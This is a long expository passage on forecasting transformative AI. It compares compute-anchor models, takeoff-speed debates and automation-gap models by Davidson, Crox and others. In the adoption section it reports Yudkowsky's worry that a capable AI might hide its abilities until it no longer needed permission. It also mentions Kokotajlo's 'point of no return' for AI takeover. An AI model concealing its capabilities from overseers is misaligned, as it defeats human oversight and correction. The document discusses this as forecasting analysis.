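The estimated length of the transition also depends on which sector is measured. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's probabilities for the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them, if that happens by 2100. For tasks across the economy, he gave a 25% chance that this takes less than a year and a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. For AI research alone, the figures were 10% and 30%. He expected AI to automate its own development first, so AI research would already be moving quickly by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's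 tasks.

### One model or many

Cotra defined transformative AI as a program or set of programs, to avoid arguing about whether a single system would cause the transformation. But her calculation covers only the cost of training a single general model. She told Filan that a collection of specialised models, perhaps with some conventional programming, might cause the same transformation sooner. Karnofsky also expects that route.

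In an invented example, the economy's cognitive work consists of ten equally valuable kinds, each with a compute threshold one order of magnitude above the last. The compute supply reaches the first threshold in 2026 and grows by one order of magnitude a year. Society is transformed in 2030 if specialised systems that do half of the work are enough, or in 2035 if it takes one model that can do all of it. If supply grew by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the two dates would be 20 years apart.

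This leaves open what the vertical axis of a progress graph should measure. Cotra described several possibilities to Filan. AI might automate 0.1% of jobs one year, 1% the next and 10% the year after. It might instead match a bee, then a fish, a bird and a primate, or develop like a child, from baby to toddler to schoolchild. She preferred biological anchors because people who extrapolate from how impressive AI seems tend to pick one of these pictures and become too confident in it.

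Her choice makes the date easier to estimate but leaves the disagreement about the path unresolved. In Cotra's first picture, the transition would end very abruptly. If AI's share of jobs grows tenfold with every order of magnitude of compute, it rises from 10% to 90% in less than one order of magnitude. AI would look unimportant for years and then take over most jobs in a single year of fast growth.

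### Continuous change or a critical threshold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about the part of the curve that the two ends leave undetermined. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of highly intelligent AI first. He argues that this version would already have almost as large an effect on growth and military power.

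Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which doubles about every 25 years. He expected output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Annual growth would then average about 19% for four years before it reached 100%. This is often called a "slow takeoff", although it would be extremely fast by historical standards. An Astral Codex Ten article compares such a change to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much lower than the one a millimetre before it. It also points out that AI has more impact early on if change is gradual, as in the table above, where the flattest curve is the first to reach 10%.

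Davidson used historical data to see how unusual an abrupt change would be. He divided the time each doubling of world output took by the time the next one took. A ratio of 4 or more counts as a fast takeoff, and a ratio of 2 or less as a slow one. The ratios were between 2 and 3 for the four doublings between 1100 and 1913, which include the industrial revolution, and below 2 for every doubling since. The ratio may have exceeded 4 around the start of agriculture. History therefore mostly supports Christiano, but it contains very few transitions of this size. The result of the test also depends on how quickly compute grows, so the same f can produce a slow takeoff if compute grows slowly and a fast one if it grows quickly.

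Yudkowsky thinks smooth inputs may not produce smooth results. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. A historian who later found the right measure would see steady growth throughout.

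His main analogy is nuclear fission, where each neutron can release others by splitting an atom. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, explains that adding a little uranium smoothly raises the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if that number is 0.999, and about 22 billion if it is 1.001. AI that designs better AI could have a similar tipping point, although Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know where it is.

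Christiano replied that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean five days instead of five years. Scott Alexander, who wrote both Astral Codex Ten articles, found the fission analogy confusing because discoveries, unlike neutrons, do not disappear. Any AI that can keep improving itself is in some sense above the tipping point, however slowly it works. He also thought that AI had already begun to help with AI research by helping programmers write code. A sudden jump would require a long period in which better AI contributes almost nothing more to AI research, followed by a sharp increase, which is possible but needs its own evidence.

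Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase changed little about how animals lived, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Quadrupling is an increase of 0.6 orders of magnitude, so if training compute rises with the square of network size, the equivalent gap for AI is 1.2 orders of magnitude. Closing it would take a little over a year with fast compute growth and almost five years with slow growth.

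Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily miss small changes that would have made them much better at both. Alexander compares this to a company that spends years designing excellent products before it sets up a sales department. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early. Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the curve somewhat. But he pointed out that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either, and that humans could build them because abilities that evolved for making hand axes turned out to be general.

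Each of them has a good argument for part of the curve. Christiano's is strongest for abilities that customers already pay for, because developers have a strong incentive to make incremental improvements. It is weaker for abilities that are worth little until several components work together, since developers may have no small improvement to sell before then. The fission example shows that smooth growth can produce an abrupt change, but not that one is likely in AI.

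The two views are hard to test in advance. Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until sudden disaster, and in Alexander's words "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Christiano offered to predict gradual progress on any measure Yudkowsky named, such as AI's revenue or the number of jobs it does, but Yudkowsky doubted that such measures track the abilities that matter. They eventually bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025, but Alexander had advised moving only a little towards Yudkowsky's view if that happened. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

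### When adoption sets the pace

People who expect slow adoption can accept the same two ends and even a sudden jump in capability. Suppose that AI becomes able to do all cognitive work at the start of 2030, but organisations take 20 years to change how they operate. Plotted against compute, AI's impact will rise over 20 orders of magnitude if compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, but over only five if it grows at a quarter of that rate. Because the delay is in years, impact depends on time as well as compute, and no single curve f(C) can describe it.

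Delays can also make a transition more abrupt. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many imperfect systems off the market. He thinks AI might destroy the world before most people can buy a self-driving car, because it could do so without the government approval that selling the cars requires. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until it no longer needed permission. In both cases, AI would have little effect on the economy until very late. Slow adoption therefore supports a forecast of gradual change only if powerful AI systems cannot have large effects until people adopt them.

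### Which decisions need more than a date

A defender of compute-extrapolation models can fairly reply that nobody built them to describe the transition. Karnofsky uses Cotra's model to set bounds on dates, and Cotra openly uses one affordable model as a stand-in for a more complicated process. An estimate of when the transition will happen is useful even if it doesn't describe how. The objection applies to people who read more into the output than it contains, for example by treating the median year as the moment when everything changes, or a slowly rising probability as evidence that change will be gradual.

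A rough date is enough for decisions that depend mainly on whether the transition is near or far. Cotra told Filan that if Open Philanthropy had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, it would have put more into efforts that take a generation to produce results, such as work with high-school students. It would also have talked less to the machine-learning researchers of the time and more to people whose children might become AI researchers in 25 or 30 years.

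How people should prepare depends on whether the transition is gradual or sudden. If it is gradual, people will see that AI is becoming dangerous before it can cause a catastrophe, and they can test systems slightly below human level. Alexander concludes that they should then put more effort into steering governments and companies through a series of new technologies. If it is sudden, they have to solve the technical problems beforehand without such tests. *MIRI Conversations* makes the same point about research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), arguing that with a fast takeoff, the risks may never look more obvious than they do now. Davidson adds that a faster transition leaves less time for AI to spread around the world, making one company or country more likely to gain decisive power.

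The shape of the transition also determines when slowing down is most useful. Suppose a government can cut the growth of compute from one order of magnitude a year to a quarter of one, but can sustain this for only four orders of magnitude of growth. If the transition spans four orders of magnitude and the government acts throughout it, the transition lasts 16 years instead of four. If the government acts over the four orders of magnitude before the transition, the transition starts 12 years later but still lasts four years. If the change is a single step, there is no transition to lengthen, so only the earlier slowdown gains time.

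*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the strongest case for slowing down during the transition rather than before it. It argues that time during the transition is worth more than time before it, so starting earlier could make sense if the transition is then slower. That case depends on the transition being long enough for people to use the extra time, and we can't infer that length from a compute threshold.

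Other plans depend on when it becomes too late to act. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for people trying to reduce AI risk is the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before anyone deploys superhuman AI or economic growth accelerates. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he wrote that he would be mildly surprised if it had not come by 2036, and expected transformative AI within five years of it, "possibly within 5 seconds". A project planned to finish just before the forecast date for transformative AI could therefore be on time or years too late, depending on how long before that date the point of no return comes.

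## Where current AI systems fall on the scale

Forecasters can learn about the middle of the scale by comparing what existing AI systems can do with the compute they required, and judging how far they have come. Forecasters have tried this since at least 2018 and have drawn opposite conclusions from the same facts.

### The dispute over "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first called "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017, took about 1.6 × 10²³, or 300,000 times as much. Compute in the largest projects had been growing about tenfold a year, and many people took this as a sign that human-level AI was closer than they had thought.

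Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the opposite conclusion was more natural. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, he pointed out that people already knew what AI systems could do. If those systems had used far more compute than people assumed, each increase in compute had achieved less than they had thought. Someone who believed that compute had grown a hundredfold since 2012, when it had really grown by 5.5 orders of magnitude, would have overestimated the value of each tenfold increase by a factor of almost three. Garfinkel added that such fast growth would soon become unaffordable, so he expected progress to slow while AI was still at a disappointing level.

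Ryan Carey, also at the institute, instead compared the trend with the brain in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). Carey calculated three milestones, using a median estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to simulate a brain, a thousand times the figure Carlsmith later settled on.

| Milestone | What it measures | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | Simulating a brain for 18 years | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| AlphaGo Zero's games | Simulating a brain for the 300 years it would take to play 2.5 million games of Go | 10²⁸ |
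| Evolution | Simulating a billion years of nervous systems | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

If the trend continued, projects would reach the childhood milestone within three and a half years. Private companies could afford to keep up the trend for about that long, and the US government for five or six years. Carey thought human-level AI would take less compute than evolution, but might come before or after the milestone based on Go.

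*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to both, summarises the disagreement in a rough equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

Garfinkel treats capability as known, so if current systems use more compute than people thought, their algorithms must be worse. For the childhood milestone, Carey assumes algorithms as efficient as the brain's and asks when compute will catch up. The 2019 reply expresses less confidence that anyone can observe capability accurately, so if compute is higher than people thought, capability may be higher too. Going by neuron counts, the reply puts game-playing systems like AlphaZero at about the level of a blackbird that lives for 18 years, a level at which nobody would expect them to do science. On this view, impressive results should arrive only as systems approach the compute of the human brain, and modest results before then are no reason for pessimism.

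A commenter noticed that if the compute of a human brain determines when AI reaches human level, AI's current abilities and rate of progress hardly matter to the forecast. The commenter asked whether Garfinkel would be right if there were a reliable measure of how far AI had to go, such as learning Atari games from only 10,000 samples. The answer was yes, provided people knew AI's position and rate of progress on that measure before they learned about the compute. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a measure exists.

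If AI's abilities rise gradually with compute, poor returns so far are evidence of a long way to go, as Garfinkel argued, but if they rise in a step, poor returns below the step are very weak evidence. Garfinkel accepted that a threshold argument could work if someone estimated the necessary compute from independent evidence, showed that it would become available before growth stopped, and showed that having it would be nearly enough. The OpenAI trend might then move the date from ten years away to five. He doubted that anyone could make all three parts convincing.

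Garfinkel and Carey were right that the trend would not last, and it broke almost at once. At tenfold growth a year, the largest training run of mid-2020 would have used several hundred times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 in 2025, growth averaged a little under threefold a year. Progress in AI did not slow down with compute growth. AlphaGo Zero could play one game, while GPT-3, trained with a similar amount of compute, could attempt almost any task involving text. The returns on compute depended heavily on what developers trained their systems to do, so a few famous results from 2018 were a poor guide to those returns.

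Grok 4 nearly reached the childhood milestone, about three and a half years later than the old trend implied. This does not settle much either, because the milestone assumes that an AI system learns as efficiently as a person, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge, and no current system meets those conditions.

### Animal brains as intermediate points

The human brain gives the scale only one point, so several researchers have added animals. In *Robots, After All* (2003), Moravec extended his retina calculation to smaller brains. By this calculation, a 1,000-MIPS personal computer of the time matched an insect's nervous system or a guppy's brain, which weighs a hundredth of a gram. He thought lizard-like robots of 10,000 MIPS could do almost any simple chore by 2020, and mouse-like robots of 300,000 MIPS, which could learn from experience, might follow by about 2033.

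He also compared the progress of robots with the fossil record. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots made similar progress in about 20 years. At that pace, robots would need about 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of evolution, which gives a date near 2038.

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. The gaming card in Byrnes's example performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, nearly 300 times Moravec's figure for a mouse. But abilities did not arrive in the order his scale implies. Computers could write essays and prove theorems before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar house, so a single position between lizard and human does not describe current systems well.

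Cotra's comparison with the honeybee is easier to test, because scientists have trained bees to classify pictures. An intern at Open Philanthropy compared one such experiment with a neural network that learns new categories from very few examples. The bees flew through a maze and had to choose which of four pictures belonged to the same category as a sample. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network scored 73% on a somewhat similar test with five categories, on which the intern estimated the bees would have scored 55%.

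The compute estimates were much further apart. The network needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. For the bee, the intern applied Carlsmith's method to a million neurons and a billion synapses, counted only the third of the brain that handles vision and learning, and guessed that a choice takes five seconds:

4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The bee therefore appears to use a thousand times as much compute. If a transformative model had the same advantage over the human brain, Cotra's median would move from 2050 to 2035. The intern had good reasons to recommend moving it only to 2045. Developers had built the network for this one task, while the bee's brain also has to control flight, navigate and find food. The bees had been trained only to match identical pictures and worked out the categories themselves. The pictures also looked tiny from where the bees made their choice, equivalent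 to about 20 by 20 pixels. One reviewer guessed that 20-fold would be a fairer estimate of a transformative model's advantage.

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, proposed a single measure for animals and machines: compute per unit of time multiplied by the time spent learning. For an AI model this is its training compute, and for an animal it is the brain's computation up to maturity. Cannell's estimates include:

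| Animal or AI system | Total FLOP during learning |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, which plays the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell argued that systems higher on the list are generally more capable, and gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032. The pattern is suggestive but has large exceptions. By OpenAI's count, AlphaGo Zero used eight times as much compute as Cannell's raven, but it could only play Go. The 2019 reply matched AlphaZero, a similar system, with a blackbird by assuming the bird learns for 18 years, whereas Cannell assumed a raven matures in about three. The same kind of system can therefore match different animals depending on how much learning time the forecaster assumes for them.

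There is also no agreed way to rank the abilities. A commenter on the 2019 reply found blackbirds far more impressive than AlphaZero, since they act in the real world and often get only one chance to learn something important. The commenter also described a raven that wanted a large piece of frozen suet and carved a circle around it with its beak, presumably without thousands of practice attempts. The reply's author answered that training resembles evolution more than a single life, so AlphaZero's millions of practice games should be compared with the experience of the bird's ancestors as well as its own. If so, Cannell's figures for animals leave out most of their training.

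Because of these choices, animal comparisons can rule out very little. A forecaster can usually find an animal that seems about as capable as a given AI system, especially after seeing what the system can do. The bee study at least compared bees and AI on a similar task, but its result still depended on a guess about how long a bee takes to decide.

### The models of 2026 against the anchors

Placing current models on Cotra's scale requires knowing their physical compute and the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Developers rarely publish their models' compute. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that it expected later models to be much bigger. Yet according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 still took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In the discussion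 that backslashN started, Nesov guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the larger Claude Fable 5.0 and perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ for its successor.

The table uses Nesov's figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six years of algorithmic progress raise this to 2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP at 3.0 times a year, or to 1.4 × 10³¹ at the newer estimate of six times a year. Each entry shows how many orders of magnitude the model is above (+) or below (−) the median requirement of one of Cotra's anchors.

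| Anchor | Physical FLOP | Effective FLOP, algorithms 3 times better a year | Effective FLOP, algorithms 6 times better a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | −1.5 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| Short horizon | −4.5 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| Genome | −7.0 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| Medium horizon | −8.0 | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| Long horizon | −11.5 | −8.7 | −6.9 |
| Evolution | −14.5 | −11.7 | −9.9 |

Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods, so effective compute is the right comparison. The difference between it and the physical compute column shows how much of the distance better algorithms have covered. Physical compute is the better comparison for the unadjusted computation of a human lifetime, which is 10²⁴ FLOP. A 2026 model exceeds that by a factor of 300.

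Suppose the transition spans four orders of magnitude, centred on the requirement. With the faster estimate of algorithmic progress, the models of 2026 are past the transition under the lifetime anchor, in the middle of it under the short-horizon anchor, and below it under every other anchor. With the slower estimate, they are inside it under both the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Changing the estimate shifts the models' position relative to the transition by 1.8 orders of magnitude, while changing the anchor shifts it by up to 13.

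### What each curve would have predicted

Observations could narrow this down if the possibilities predict different things. Take 10³⁰ effective FLOP as a round figure between the two estimates. The S-shaped formula for AI's impact then gives these shares of full transformative impact for 2026:

| Anchor | Step | Rise over 1 order of magnitude | Rise over 4 | Rise over 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 100% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
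| Short horizon | 0% | 1% | 25% | 37% |
| Medium horizon | 0% | Under 0.1% | 0.7% | 8% |
| Long horizon | 0% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

To relate these shares to economic data, suppose full impact means annual growth rises tenfold, from 3% to about 30%. An impact of 25% would then add about 7 percentage points to growth, an impact of 8% about 2 points, and an impact of 0.7% about 0.2 points.

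**Capability.** Progress on tests is fast and accelerating. Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

These tests have become less useful as models have improved. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, METR's older set of tasks is mostly too easy to measure the length of task that the best models can complete half the time. In METR's November 2026 capability update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the same problem with tests of abilities that matter to AI research.

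Loss can still distinguish between models that answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from its ability to predict, or equivalently compress, a large body of data. Pachocki proposes that developers use loss to compare their models and agree on safety standards. But loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so it can understate what the finished model can do.

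All these measures can show that AI is improving and roughly how fast. They are close to what the commenter asked for in 2019, except that nobody knows which score corresponds to transformative AI. If that score were 180 on Epoch AI's index, progress at the past year's rate of 20 points would reach it in about four months, but if it were 250, that would take almost four years. The capability data therefore fit both a gradual curve that is already well under way and the approach to a step.

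**Use and revenue.** Businesses and consumers are spending rapidly growing amounts on AI. Epoch AI notes that revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than total world compute has grown. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. That is only about 0.1% of world output, although revenue excludes any value users get from AI beyond what they pay.

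By this measure, the world is in the bottom-right part of the table or just below a sharp rise. AI products earn $100 billion, so they already have some economic value, which rules out a literal step with no effect beforehand. A steep curve remains possible, because 0.1% is negligible compared with the industrial revolution.

AI companies themselves use AI far more heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems. This has a smaller effect on research than you might expect from the percentage. Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out a task someone else has specified, finding a way to reach a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. Writing code can involve any of these, and the last is the work of Anthropic's most senior staff.

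*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. If faster engineering speeds up overall progress so little in the industry that uses AI most, a large gain in capability could easily have a small effect on the whole economy.

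Economy-wide productivity, or output per hour worked, is the measure closest to the definition of transformative AI, and the one on which AI has had the least visible effect. If hours worked stayed the same, the faster growth in these examples would appear almost entirely as higher productivity. No large economy is growing by even 10% a year. If AI capabilities affect the economy without delay, this rules out the lifetime anchor with any of the four curves and counts strongly against the short-horizon anchor with a gradual curve. The medium-horizon anchor with the flattest curve predicts an extra 2 percentage points of growth, which should be visible but would be hard to separate from ordinary economic fluctuations. The other combinations in the table predict effects too small to detect.

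A fairly short delay in adoption changes this result. If organisations take four years to make use of a new capability, the economy of 2026 would reflect the AI of 2022, which had about four orders of magnitude less effective compute. If the rise in impact spans four orders of magnitude, the lifetime anchor would then predict an impact of about 9% instead of 90%.

The measures can therefore give different results without any of them being wrong. Suppose two forecasters both expect a rise over four orders of magnitude. One uses the short-horizon anchor with a delay of a little over three years, and the other uses the medium-horizon anchor with no delay. Both predict an economic impact of 0.7% in 2026, and their predictions will match in every later year as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. They disagree only about capability. The first thinks AI is about a quarter of the way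 through the transition, while the second thinks the transition has barely started. Productivity figures cannot show which forecaster is right, and capability tests could do so only if somebody knew which score marks the threshold.

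## Models that add an account of the transition

Since 2023, several forecasters have built models that estimate both when the transition will come and how long it will last. Estimating its length requires an assumption about how AI's abilities grow between the start and end of the transition, and one or two numbers usually determine most of that assumption.

### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy takes its threshold from Cotra's anchors and adds a second, lower one. His best guess is that training AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks, which he calls AGI, would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. Training AI that could readily perform 20% of these tasks would take 10³² FLOP. The ratio between the two amounts, here 10⁴, is the *effective FLOP gap*. About half of the world's $100 trillion annual output pays for human labour, so AI at the lower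 threshold would automate a fifth of that work, worth about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson combines several kinds of evidence for the size of the gap:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | A training run 300 times larger, at 10²⁷ effective FLOP, would probably still not reach 20% of tasks | Under 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
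| Brain size | A tenfold larger brain might add 120 IQ points, and a tenfold larger network takes about 100 times the training compute | About 2 |
| Reorganising work | If automating part of a job is nearly as hard as automating all of it, the two points lie close together | Smaller |
| Horizon length | Easy tasks may need feedback within ten seconds, and the hardest only after a month | Over 5 |

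Davidson's guess of four is a compromise, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The brain-size figure extrapolates far from a small correlation, since the data suggest only that a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI might automate a fifth of work through speed and memory alone, long before it can do the rest, which would make the gap larger. The GPT comparison depends on Davidson's impression of what two language models could do. None of this evidence measures how many economic tasks a given amount of compute automates.

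### From a gap to a number of years

Davidson converts the gap into a length of time by estimating how fast effective compute will grow while AI crosses it. A simple calculation that assumes no help from AI gives growth of about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude would take about eight years.

His full model adds a feedback loop. When AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a limit. Annual growth in inputs to hardware research rises from about 4% to 17%, and annual growth in software research labour rises from about 20% to 25%. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for hardware and 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency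 for software.

AI also takes over part of the research. If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remainder, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Plentiful AI labour on the automated tasks adds more, up to a limit that depends on how badly the other tasks hold everything back. Davidson's best guess for that limit gives a maximum factor of 1/(1 − *x*)³:

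- With 20% of tasks automated, output rises 1.25-fold to 2-fold.
- With 50%, it rises 2-fold to 8-fold.
- With 75%, it rises 4-fold to 64-fold.

Faster research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks and speeds up research again. The full model limits these gains because a shortage of machinery can slow hardware research and a shortage of compute for experiments can slow software research. The table shows how each step changes the time between 20% and 100% automation.

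| Step | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at half an order a year | 8 |
| Add further bottlenecks on human investment | 12 |
| Add partial automation of research and the economy | 5 |
| Allow for uncertainty in the inputs | 4 |
| Allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The transition takes less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Uncertainty shortens the median transition because a low compute requirement for AGI rules out a large gap. Davidson found it hard to get a transition of more than ten years unless AGI would take at least 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods.

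The feedback also makes the transition end sooner. With the same distribution for the compute requirement, Davidson's model gives a median AGI date of 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's. Help from earlier AI systems accounts for about six years of the difference.

Davidson explains clearly how the transition could speed itself up. But the size of the gap is still a guess, and his range of one to eight orders of magnitude is about as wide as the range of curves that the two ends allow. The ambiguity is now in the size of the gap, which forecasters can at least debate directly.

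### What the interpolation assumes

The two points leave the rest of the curve undetermined, so the model also needs a rule for all other shares of tasks. Its code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale, with 50% automation four steps below the full requirement and 20% automation seven steps below. It then continues downwards in steps of the same size.

A published critique shows that this rule has a strange consequence. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as previously thought, but does not change the estimate for 20% of tasks. The requirement for AGI rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, the gap rises from 10⁴ to 10⁷, and the code produces these requirements:

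| Share of tasks automated | Steps below full automation | FLOP before the change | FLOP after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 4 | 10^33.7 | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 7 | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| First tasks | 10.5 | 10³⁰ | 10^28.5 |

The larger gap lengthens every step, including those below 20%. Automating 5% of tasks therefore takes less than a tenth as much compute as before, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. As a result, investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

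The opposite change has an equally odd result. If a forecaster thinks that a clever trick would take AI from 20% to 100% with no extra compute, the gap is 1 and every step has zero length. Even the easiest task then requires 10³² FLOP, and the wake-up comes three years later.

The critic rewrote the rule so that requirements below 20% depend only on the 20% level. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks then no longer changes the date of the wake-up, and the transition takes 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replied that if the later tasks are close together in difficulty, the earlier ones probably are too. That is a sensible default, but he expected the gap between 1% and 20% to be at least roughly as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, and the code makes it about half as large.

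The critique also disputes one of Davidson's main lessons, that a slower transition brings AGI *earlier* if the requirement for AGI stays fixed. This holds in the model because a wider gap means that useful AI arrives sooner and starts to help with research, but in reality whatever slows the transition may also delay its end. For example, if developers lack good data for the harder tasks, progress could stall after AI has automated the easy ones, and investors might lose interest. Changing one parameter while holding the others fixed cannot show what happens when a single cause affects several of them. This objection is harder to answer than the one about the code, because rewriting the interpolation does not remove it.

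### Locating current systems on the curve

John Crox's 2025 update, which replaced Davidson's growth rates with faster measured ones, also lowered the compute threshold for full automation. Crox estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He estimated that training them took about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, measured relative to 2022 methods. Davidson's curve places 2.5% automation five to six orders of magnitude below full automation, so Crox calculated that full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP, a five-thousandth of Davidson's figure.

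Davidson's original settings gave full automation of the economy in about 2040. The faster growth rates alone move that date to late 2034, and the lower threshold alone moves it to 2032. Both changes together move it to late 2028.

The evidence for 2.5% is indirect. In METR's tests of research engineering, the best systems of the time scored about as well as human experts who worked for four hours. Crox admits that the percentage is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1% to 10% possible. An error within that range does little harm, because 1% and 10% are only about one order of magnitude apart on Davidson's curve, or roughly a year of growth at the measured rate. The gap matters more, as Crox's three scenarios illustrate:

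| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks AI could automate in 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth of compute and algorithms | No slowdown | Modest slowdown | Serious slowdown |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2028 | About 2036 |

AI had not come close to automating the whole economy by early December 2026, so the aggressive scenario was too fast.

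Crox's method reverses the effect of the gap on the date. Davidson fixes the top of the curve, so a larger gap means the first useful systems arrive earlier, and their help with research then brings AGI forward too. Crox fixes a point near the bottom, so a larger gap delays full automation. Using observations of current systems therefore makes the forecast depend less on comparisons with the brain and more on the gap, for which Crox still relies on Davidson's evidence.

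### Investment as a choice

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, adds a fuller account of investment and the economy. Davidson sets the growth of spending after the wake-up in advance, whereas in GATE spending depends on its expected returns. Investment in chips, research and other capital reduces current consumption but raises later output as AI takes over more tasks. Expanding quickly costs extra, which limits the pace. A forecaster can therefore use GATE to estimate how much investment would be worthwhile if AI were about to automate a large share of work.

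According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. GATE derives the training requirement in the same way as Cotra. Like Davidson's model, it spreads automation over a range of compute, from the amount needed to automate 20% of tasks to the amount needed to automate all of them. Its account of investment helps to explain how quickly the transition happens, but GATE still assumes the size of this compute gap, so it has the same ambiguity there as Davidson's model.

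### Coding tasks in place of the brain

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, dropped the brain as an anchor in its December 2025 model, arguing that trends in benchmark scores had become better evidence of how much compute AGI requires. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon for coding tasks to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.

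Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to be an automated coder. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether it needs to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, or tasks that would take a person 100 years. The second horizon is 1,200 times as long as the first, or about ten doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, reaching it would take almost three and a half years longer.

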